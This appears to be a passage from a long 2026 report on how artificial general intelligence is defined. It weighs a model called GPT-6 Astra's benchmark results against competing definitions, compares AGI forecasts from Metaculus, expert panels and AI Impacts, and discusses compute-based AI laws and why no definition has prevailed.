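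With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote its notes in a compact code it invented, recording where things were and the sequence of moves to make. Once the leading models understood how a game worked, they usually played it about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games, and brute-force methods still did.

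Astra was efficient in its actions but expensive to run. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 if they completed it, so Astra was about twenty times as expensive. The expense matters little for Chollet's idea of intelligence, which concerns how much experience a learner needs, but it would matter to an employer.

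ARC Prize called the result a major milestone, and its president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model is the best they have ever tested. But ARC Prize also wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", and repeated its earlier warning that reaching the maximum score on the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports.

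### Whether the harness counts

TNW argues that an assembled system scored 99.9 percent, while the product on sale is a model. This is true for a developer who buys access to the model and builds everything else. But TNW also notes that any developer can switch on the adapter's features, and OpenAI says it uses them in ChatGPT. ChatGPT users are therefore using something closer to the system that scored 99.9 percent.

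ARC Prize had a good reason to keep custom harnesses out of its official scores at first. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at only three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent in a version of another game, but in a different game the model scored 0 with or without it. The researchers had put some of their own understanding into the software, which helped only in games that happened to suit it, so a score achieved this way partly measures the researchers' intelligence.

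This objection doesn't apply to the provider adapter, which contains no strategy for the games. It prevents the model from forgetting what it has just worked out. Human testers also kept their memories between moves and would have done badly without them, so it seems fair to count the adapter as part of Astra when judging whether Astra can match people. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, but it now publishes both scores.

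TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's score on that harness, 62.7 percent, which is still a large improvement in two months.

Astra may also not be the only model that can get a near-perfect score. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16 percent. The significance of such a score depends heavily on which games the system played. ARC Prize itself released a harness that gets 100 percent on the public games by replaying moves that people had made. But if Opus 5 can do nearly as well on private games with a harness that contains no hints, Astra's 99.9 percent is weaker evidence of an ability particular to Astra.

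A harness can also hold a model back. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had painstakingly written instructions for its models, and that some of these now made Astra perform worse because it could find better methods by itself. If he is right, Astra needs less human guidance than its predecessors, which counts in favour of its generality.

The system must be the same in every test, however much of the harness you include. In the same week, OpenAI announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped to turn it into a form that a computer could check. AGI Society rightly says that results from several AI systems together don't necessarily show what Astra can do, so even if the proof is correct, Astra gets credit only for its part in the checking.

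### Results outside the games

OpenAI itself reported most of Astra's other results, including a score of 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6 percent. It scored 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, two benchmarks for agents that carry out tasks.

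Astra solved almost all of those mathematics problems but scored 41 percent on AutomationBench, which tests routine work on a computer. You'd expect a person that good at mathematics to cope with such work. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, whom Entrepreneur cites, calls this kind of system "jagged AGI", meaning that it is superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. But the percentages don't share a scale, and without human results on the same AutomationBench tasks, nobody can tell whether 41 percent is far below what an office worker would score or slightly above it.

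The differences between Astra and earlier models are easier to interpret than Astra's absolute scores. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that Sol scored 65.7 percent on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took about 40. OpenAI later tested Astra on everyday tasks such as shopping, budgeting and planning meals. About 100 users wrote the tasks and the marking schemes. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, Astra scored 80 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for a model from December 2025.

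Small differences in OpenAI's figures don't mean much. TNW, citing Fortune, says the company changed five figures after publishing its announcement. OpenAI's page changed Astra's rate of invented facts on an internal test from 4.2 percent to 2 percent, then back to 4.2 percent. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

Outside testers were less impressed. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's hallucination rate on the company's knowledge test was 51 percent, down from 92 but still high. Astra gained about 80 Elo points over its predecessor on long office tasks and lost about as many on a test that weights tasks by their economic value. A lead of 80 points means winning about 61 percent of comparisons. TNW reports that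 Artificial Analysis replaced this version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the overall ranking was soon out of date. The drop on economically valuable tasks is more interesting, because OpenAI defines AGI in terms of such tasks.

### Older tests and a list of ten tasks

On 10 September the AGI Society, which has its own academic conference and journal, published a comparison of Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The society first says that no test for AGI is generally accepted, then goes through proposals including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test, the levels of Morris and colleagues, and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars.

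Some of the older tests have no results for Astra itself. The entry for the imitation game relies on results from earlier GPT models, which are reasonable evidence because Astra is presumably no worse at conversation.

The entry for the Lovelace Test also relies on earlier models. To pass, a machine has to produce something that its designers can't explain from its design. That would have been a demanding standard for a program whose engineers had written every rule, but it may be too easy for a neural network, because nobody at OpenAI can trace exactly how Astra produces even an ordinary paragraph. The test closely resembles Vannacci's demand for behaviour that a model's mechanism can't explain, yet he thinks language models don't meet that demand.

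Other tests need a body. In the coffee test, which the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested, a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. You could give a language model a robot body, but then you'd also be testing the robot. This matters only if AGI has to include physical skills, which most of the definitions in the table below leave out.

Marcus and Brundage's list is more recent. They devised it to settle a bet about what AI could do by the end of 2027, and treated success on at least eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Seven of the tasks are things that some competent people do:

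- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel, beyond what the text says outright
- write short biographies without making things up
- learn a new video game within minutes or hours
- write a persuasive legal brief without inventing any cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert
- convert mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

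The other three tasks are writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A system that managed all seven ordinary tasks would still have to do one of these, so hardly any human would pass. The list therefore sets a standard well beyond ordinary human generality.

Astra's results bear on several of the tasks but don't come close to eight successes. The ARC-AGI-3 games are good evidence for the video game task, although commercial games are longer and more complicated. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the last of the seven, but that was a single proof, and Marcus and Brundage ask for arbitrary ones. The hallucination results count against it on biographies and legal briefs.

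### The verdicts

In the table, "not measured" means the definition could give an answer but the necessary tests are missing. "Cannot be decided" means more testing wouldn't settle the matter. The last column distinguishes published positions from the author's inferences.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Cannot be decided | Nobody can compute the score, and no particular score counts as AGI | Author's inference |
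| Chollet and ARC Prize | Not measured | Astra learned one kind of game as efficiently as people, but the definition covers any human skill | ARC Prize declines to call it AGI; the label is the author's inference |
| Levels of AGI: Emerging | Met | Weaker models already had this rating | Author's inference |
| Levels of AGI: Competent | Not measured | There is no agreed list of tasks or required share of them | Author's inference |
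| Legg's minimal AGI | Not measured | It requires months of searching for weaknesses | Author's inference |
| Legg's full AGI | Not met | Astra fails tasks that some people can do | Author's inference |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not met | Astra's lasting memory depends on notes, which they count as a workaround | Author's inference |
| OpenAI Charter | Not measured | The published results don't cover most valuable work | EconoTimes |
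| Sequoia | Met | Sequoia accepted weaker agents in January | Author's inference |
| NFX | Not measured | It depends on how often people check Astra's work | Author's inference |

The verdict on Chollet's definition is the closest to changing. Astra has matched people at learning unfamiliar games, at least with the adapter, but it might not match them at learning a language or a trade. The verdict also depends on what was in Astra's training data. ARC Prize suspects that developers trained models, deliberately or not, on material similar to its first two sets of puzzles. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the correct colour code for the puzzles without being given it. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of home-made games, that would count as prior experience under Chollet's formula and lower Astra's score. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but outsiders can't inspect the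 training data.

Legg's full AGI is easier to rule out because it covers the whole range of human cognition, so one clear gap is enough. Somebody can presumably do the computer-use tasks that Astra fails, since whoever designs such a test has to know what a correct result looks like. Failing these tasks doesn't rule out minimal AGI, because most people might fail them too.

The verdict under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition depends on not counting written notes as memory, a choice many people would reject. They haven't published a total score for Astra, but they gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories, and Brockman described written notes, rather than lasting changes to the network, as the method that has worked so well. If notes count as memory, as he thinks they should, the verdict becomes "not measured". Astra might still lose points for recalling facts unreliably.

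OpenAI could do more to settle whether Astra meets the company's own definition of AGI. EconoTimes points out that OpenAI's announcement gave no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's benchmark of office work, though even a perfect score would be evidence about only part of the economy.

Astra meets Sequoia's definition, which is hard to fail because it sets no threshold. METR's later results for Astra on week-long tasks strengthen the case, but the definition doesn't require them.

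Pete Flint of NFX would probably say that Astra qualifies, since his test is whether people stop checking AI's answers, and he thinks they already rely on AI by default. Brockman says that about 300 million people take health questions to ChatGPT every week, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them check the answers. A critic quoted in Entrepreneur uses nearly the same standard but reaches the opposite conclusion. This critic defines AGI as the point at which you can safely trust the output without checking it, and says "we are not there".

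Newer models have already overtaken Astra. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) lists twelve major releases by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, including GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases don't change the verdicts in the table, which are about the September model. Higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't settle whether a newer model meets Chollet's definition, because Astra's score was already close to the maximum and the missing evidence concerns other skills.

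The most impressive later claim comes from Zvi, who reports in his weekly newsletter (*AI #196*) that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. If the proof holds, it is the sort of exceptional achievement that Legg requires for full AGI. But a person also worked on the proof, and Legg's definition requires one system to cover everything from physics to symphonies.

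In early December, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. This is only one user's opinion, but if he's right, the same update could bring a model closer to an academic definition of AGI and further from a functional one.

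## How the choice of definition changes forecasts and rules

Forecasters have to decide what would count as AGI before anyone has built it. Forecasts available in 2026 gave its probable arrival as 2027, 2028, 2030 or 2050. Most of these dates refer to different events, so they conflict less than they seem to. Legislators also have to write their conditions in advance, and the best-known AI laws avoid the term "AGI".

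### A video game and a model car

Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can make forecasts, has one question about the first "weakly general AI system" and another about the first "general AI system", each with more than 1,700 forecasters. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029, and 8 November 2030 for the general system, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

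The forecasts used to be later. In late October 2025, the median for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020) was 17 October 2027, and the median for the general system was June 2033. The first date has since moved earlier by only about six weeks, and the second by more than two and a half years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that Metaculus forecasters in 2020 expected AGI around 2070.

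An early version of the weak question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, sets four conditions. A single system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for fooling judges in typed conversation
- score at least 90 percent on sentences with an ambiguous word, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the system has to work out what "it" refers to
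- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be integrated enough to explain its exam answers or describe what it is doing in the game, so a bundle of four specialised programs would not qualify. Metaculus says a typical college-educated person could easily meet all four conditions.

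The conditions for the general system are harder, and Metaculus says only that at least some humans can meet them. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* preserves a copy of the conditions from February 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try hard to expose it. It must assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions. It must average 90 percent on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Finally, it must solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems, a condition that Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* also reproduces.

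80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that the model car requirement could delay this date for years after AI has taken over most office work. It adds that the definition is also too easy because it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet every condition and still be unable to do most remote jobs. Ledger, the insurance system that forgets each day's lessons, would fail because of the model car, even though its owners don't need that ability.

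The word "reliably" is also a weaker requirement than it sounds, because Metaculus accepts a single well-designed demonstration for the Turing test and for the model car. If a robot has a 10 percent chance of assembling the car on each attempt, a developer who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of filming at least one success.

### Legg and the expert panel

In the interview where he described his three tiers, Shane Legg gave a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028. According to The Decoder, he expected full AGI, in his sense, three to six years after minimal AGI.

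The much later date of 2050 comes from a panel of AI experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

1. It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, judged by how people performed in 2025.
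2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The panelists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80 percent. Assuming this happened before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events, also said 80 percent but gave 2047 as the median year.

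News reports can easily leave out the "if". An expert who gives both median answers thinks there is a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, so she doesn't think it is more likely than not by then. Her overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the conditional chances for 2050 (50 percent) and 2065 (75 percent), so her date would be around 2057. This is only a rough estimate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.

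Legg's 2028 and the panel's 2050 are therefore compatible, because a system that can do what most people can do may be far from outperforming very good lawyers, architects and accountants at their own jobs. His dates for full AGI are harder to reconcile with the panel's, because a machine that met his definition of full AGI should be able to outperform those professionals too. It might be too expensive at first, or the company might keep it to itself, but those obstacles would have to last more than fifteen years to explain the difference, so Legg does expect faster progress than the median expert.

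Other results confirm that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, experts and the general public when an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the general public. Likewise, 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters using Metaculus's definition gave only a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048. They answered before the release of ChatGPT, and Metaculus may attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

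The experts may also be too cautious. They expected the best 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. While the survey was still running, METR published an 80 percent time horizon of 3.1 hours for one of Anthropic's models.

### Every task and every occupation

The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from surveys of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. It used two definitions. *High-level machine intelligence* is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. These are the years by which the researchers thought there was a 50 percent chance of each:

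| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, points this out and concludes that the respondents apparently read the definitions differently.

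AI Impacts put the question about tasks to only some of the participants, so it may be unfair to say, as people often do, that the same experts contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, and it would be very surprising if their expectations of technology really differed by 69 years.

Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. AI Impacts' definition doesn't support this, since it covers only whether the machines *could* be built. Respondents may have been thinking about deployment anyway. "Every occupation" might have reminded them of nurses, judges and priests, and how reluctant people would be to replace them, while "every task" might suggest things like writing, coding and solving puzzles. A journalist could truthfully report that AI researchers expect machines to match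 people in 2047 or in 2116, depending on the definition.

The way a question is framed can also change forecasts. AI Impacts sometimes names a probability and asks for the year, and sometimes names a year and asks for the probability. Sarma and colleagues say that framing effects can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. They also call the 2023 survey the most recent large one, and its answers are now three years old.

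### What a forecast question has to settle

This table compares the forecasts on some of the points where their definitions differ.

| Forecast | Standard | Physical work | Limit on cost | Date for a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general | Four tests that a typical graduate could pass | No | None | September 2027 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Cognitive tasks most people can do | No | None | 2028 |
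| Metaculus, general | Four harder tests | One model car | None | November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, every task | Better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | No | Five times human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, every occupation | Better than human workers | Yes | Cheaper than people | 2116 |

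A question also has to specify whether one system must do everything, how often the system may fail, and who decides in a dispute. Both Metaculus questions require a single system, while AI Impacts' definition of full automation would allow a different machine for each occupation. In the early version of the weak question, its author and two experts of his choice would settle disputes by vote.

The number of copies of an AI that can run at once can matter as well. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* counts AI as able to automate remote work if it could do nearly all of it for any single company, even if there isn't enough computing power to do it for every company at once. An economist predicting unemployment would need a definition that also requires enough computing power for every company.

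Finally, forecasters have to know whether they are predicting an ability or its consequences. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably changes the economy. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release, but the dates can still be years apart. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

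A single clause can change whether a model meets a definition. The weak Metaculus question allows no more than ten SAT exams in a model's training data. GPT-6 Astra solves extremely hard research mathematics, so it would almost certainly meet the mathematics condition without this clause. But its training data covers much of the internet and probably includes more than ten SAT exams, so Astra probably fails, as would any later model trained in the same way, however capable. A developer might have to train a special model to satisfy the clause. Forecasters may expect the judges to overlook it, in which case they are partly predicting how three people will vote.

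Like Chollet, the clause's author reasonably wanted to exclude a system that had practised on the same exam. Oddly, the harder Metaculus question has no such limit for MMLU, a benchmark whose questions leading models have probably seen.

Cost can have a similar effect. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra cost roughly 19 times as much per game as a person who finished one. If playing those games were a job, Astra would be good enough but would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost. If the price halved every year, it would fall below that limit after two years, so this clause alone would delay AGI by that long. The words "commercially available" could cause another delay, because they exclude systems that a company uses only internally, like the model behind OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof.

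### Laws that count operations and revenue

Legislators could write a law that takes effect when a company builds AGI, but people would then disagree about whether a company had built it. Sarma and colleagues describe policy exercises in 2024 in which participants' recommendations varied greatly depending on how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it.

The European Union's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which display significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition requires breadth but not human-level performance, so the models behind ordinary chatbots meet it. Developers have further duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication). A developer can argue that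 its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models trained with fewer operations.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its strictest duties on developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act originally used both training compute and training cost, but amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53.

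A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of adjustable values in the network (its parameters) times the number of pieces of text it reads in training (tokens). An invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would need:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

The model would be above the European threshold but far below California's. If its developer stopped training at 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold, though the model might be almost as capable.

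The American defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year orders the Pentagon to set up a committee whose work includes AGI. A committee can start studying AGI with only a rough definition, but a company needs a clearer one to know whether it must file a report. In 2025 the senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that defines "artificial superintelligence" roughly as a system that works autonomously for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds people in most domains, and could change itself in ways that escape human control. A court would find each part of this definition hard to apply. To determine which systems developers must submit for evaluation, the bill uses a simpler test of whether training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

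Counting operations helps mainly because a developer can estimate the total before training begins and so know which rules will apply. Revenue is also easy to check from a company's accounts. OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar choice when they replaced AGI in their contract with dates and a payment cap.

But computing power is a poor measure of ability. Sarma and colleagues call thresholds based on it crude, because the same amount of computing power can produce very different abilities, developers can aim just below the line, and the figures are often secret. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score rose sharply with a better harness, although its training hadn't changed, and a law that counts only training operations would treat Astra with either harness as the same system.

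Fixed computing thresholds also become less suitable as methods improve. If developers needed half as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. California's law would no longer cover new models of that ability unless somebody lowered the threshold. Revenue is a fair guide to whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but a small laboratory with no customers could still build a very dangerous model.

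Legislators could instead set rules for particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already use such thresholds in their safety policies. Sarma and colleagues point out that dangerous abilities may appear before AGI under any definition, so a safety law that applied only once AGI arrived could come too late. For job losses, they suggest tracking changes in the economy, which usually leaves more time to react.

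Tests of dangerous abilities fit the purpose of a safety law better than a count of operations does, but they are harder to enforce because results depend on the harness and testers may miss something the model can do. A sensible compromise would be to use computing power only to decide which models need testing, and to base developers' obligations on the test results. Regulators would still need a way to apply the rules to a dangerous model that was trained with little computing power, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

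## Why no definition has won

The best-known AI laws avoid the term AGI, and OpenAI and Microsoft eventually removed it from their payment terms. Most other people who argue about AI still use it, but they haven't agreed on a meaning almost thirty years after Gubrud introduced it. There are several explanations, and they imply different things about how the argument should go.

### Vagueness

The simplest explanation is that ability comes in degrees. Nobody can say how many tasks a system must handle before it becomes general, just as nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap. AGI is even harder to define than a heap because ability also has many dimensions. If one system remembers better and another reasons better, there may be no fact about which is closer to AGI.

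When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Others thought o3 was barely an improvement. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor guess that the two sides had different kinds of work in mind. A model can be close to automating one job but far from automating another.

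Vagueness explains only part of the disagreement. If it were the whole explanation, people would argue only about borderline cases, and they would agree more as models improved and passed every reasonable line. But Ledger, the insurance system that forgets each day's lessons, isn't a borderline case. It is far above the line for office work and far below the line for lasting learning. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 didn't produce agreement either.

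Vagueness also doesn't prevent people from agreeing on a line. Children grow up gradually, but many countries treat them as adults at 18, and most people accept that this is partly arbitrary. So vagueness alone doesn't explain why people haven't agreed on a line for AGI.

### An argument about what is worth achieving

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) argued that some concepts inevitably lead to endless disputes about their proper use. His examples were art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life. He thought no argument could settle these disputes, even though each side could offer respectable arguments and evidence.

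He illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points, no judges and no final. One team specialises in bowling fast, another in bowling straight. Each team's supporters think it plays the game best and try to win over everyone else. The supporters may all admit that one team currently has the largest following, but that doesn't settle which team plays best, because they disagree about what good bowling is.

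The first five of Gallie's seven conditions define an essentially contested concept, and the last two distinguish it from a word that people are simply confused about.

| Gallie's condition | Does AGI meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. The term credits someone with a valued achievement | Mostly, though some people see AGI chiefly as a danger |
| 2. The achievement has several parts, but people value it as a whole | Yes: breadth, performance, learning and autonomy |
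| 3. People can rank the parts differently | Yes: Chollet puts learning first, and OpenAI's Charter puts paid work first |
| 4. New circumstances can change what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes: people now argue about whether a model's written notes are memory |
| 5. Each side knows that others use the term differently and defends its own use | Usually |
| 6. All sides accept the authority of an original example | Doubtful |
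| 7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps them live up to that example | Partly |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that "intelligence", and "general intelligence" with it, has several of these properties. It leaves open whether the sides share an original example. The obvious candidate is the human being, the example used by Pennachin and Goertzel and by Hendrycks and colleagues. But Legg and Hutter define intelligence with an equation that doesn't mention people, and LeCun and his co-authors deny that human intelligence is general. For democracy, Gallie's example was a long tradition of revolts against inequality, including the French Revolution, that very different parties claim as their own. If AGI has no equivalent, some of the sides are defining different concepts, and it would be better to give those concepts different names.

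Competition between the sides has done some good. Complaints that models had memorised the answers led researchers to build better tests. But Gallie warned that such competition can do more harm than good, for instance if it creates savage political divisions.

Gallie's account predicts that better machines won't end the dispute, and so far they haven't. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, when Microsoft researchers reported signs of general intelligence in GPT-4 in 2023, their critics largely agreed about what the model had done but not about whether it counted as general intelligence. Gallie contrasted such disputes with science, where scientists eventually reject most theories because they broadly agree on how to choose between them.

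### One word for several jobs

People may also disagree because they need the definition for different things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes four uses. Researchers who want a shared vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness. Forecasters need something that follows a measurable trend. A judge or an auditor needs a verdict that independent people would agree on, and a safety regulator needs early warning, even if there are some false alarms. In addition to these four, buyers only want to know whether a system can do their own work.

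To see how these needs conflict, suppose 10 of 100 models could do serious harm. One test flags all 10, along with 30 harmless models. Another flags only 6 of the 10, along with 1 harmless model. A regulator might well choose the first test, because an unnecessary inspection does much less harm than a disaster. A court deciding whether a company loses a valuable licence would have good reason to prefer the second, because three quarters of the models the first test flags are harmless.

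Even one person can need two incompatible things from a definition. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out in AI Snake Oil, people care about AGI because of what they expect it to do to the world, but they want to recognise it by examining the system itself. The problem with definitions based on effects is that effects depend on more than the system. An AI, however capable, can't outperform medical researchers if society won't let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because nobody can observe those workings well. Definitions based on test results are easy to apply, but they encourage developers to build systems that pass the tests but aren't much use otherwise.

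Different purposes seem to explain most of the disagreement between professions, but Gallie's account seems to explain disagreement within a single profession better. People sometimes stop arguing once they have said what they want the definition for. OpenAI and Microsoft needed to know when the payments would end, and a date and a cap settled that. Metaculus has two AGI questions with very different conditions, and forecasters can answer both. But Gallie noticed that people often keep arguing even after they discover that they use a word for different purposes, and this happens with AGI too. Chen and colleagues and their critics want to know much the same thing, whether machines have general intelligence, and they still disagree.

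### Who gains from an early or a late AGI

Companies have strong reasons to announce AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention valuations, market share and the ability to attract staff. If investors have paid for a promise of AGI within a few years, failing to deliver it could be very expensive. Companies also have reasons to wait, such as avoiding regulation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that OpenAI's economic definition suits both positions, and that the same company can take one with investors and the other with regulators. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, add that the $100 billion profit condition in the Microsoft deal may have rewarded waiting.

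A company can also benefit from choosing what to measure. One that sells an excellent coding model, for example, has an obvious reason to treat coding as important. Fletcher and Khan report that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some models may already be a kind of AGI and compared Claude's coding with that of the company's best engineers. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes an "Economic Turing Test". An AI passes for a given job if an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI, and transformative AI arrives when AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. Mann also has a stake in the definition, but his test is demanding, and people with a stake can propose good tests.

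Verdicts on whether a model is AGI have matched the speaker's incentives in these cases. OpenAI denied in court that GPT-4 was AGI while it depended on Microsoft for money, and Elon Musk, who owned a competitor, said that it was. In September 2026, when no contract depended on the term any longer, OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. We would expect these verdicts if incentives alone decided them, but Astra was also a much better model than GPT-4. It would be stronger evidence if a company changed its verdict on the same model after its incentives changed.

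Financial interests also don't easily explain why academics disagree when neither verdict would earn them money. But a well-known sceptic or the designer of a popular benchmark may want to protect a reputation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts such commitments as interests but says that they deserve different weight from financial ones, and that benefiting from a definition doesn't show that somebody chose it strategically. Its author accordingly discloses that government adoption of the framework would be professionally useful.

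Interests have more influence on whose definition people hear about. A few laboratories, governments and benchmark designers write the definitions that everyone else borrows. The same paper reports that 19 Latin American countries produce about 6.6 percent of the world's output but receive only 1.12 percent of its investment in AI. If one of these countries wrote a borrowed definition of AGI into law, it would probably have little say in later revisions of that definition.

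### What mathematics can settle

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, offers a more radical explanation, which is that "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning unless the speaker specifies four things:

- T, the set of tasks
- μ (mu), how often each task comes up
- Π (pi), how to score performance
- B, the available resources, such as computing power, memory and time

Given these, a system is AGI if it satisfies nine axioms, which include adapting to a task, transferring skills, pursuing goals and obeying constraints. The breadth axiom, for example, is:

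P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ (theta) is the pass mark and δ (delta) is the share of tasks the system may fail. With δ = 0.05, the system has to pass at least 95 percent of the tasks it encounters.

Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can be AGI for one mix of tasks and not for another. This is true but unsurprising. The proof compares two mixes of one task each, one that the system does well and one that it does badly. It also exposes a weakness in the axioms, which allow a system to count as AGI for a single task, though hardly anyone would call such a system general.

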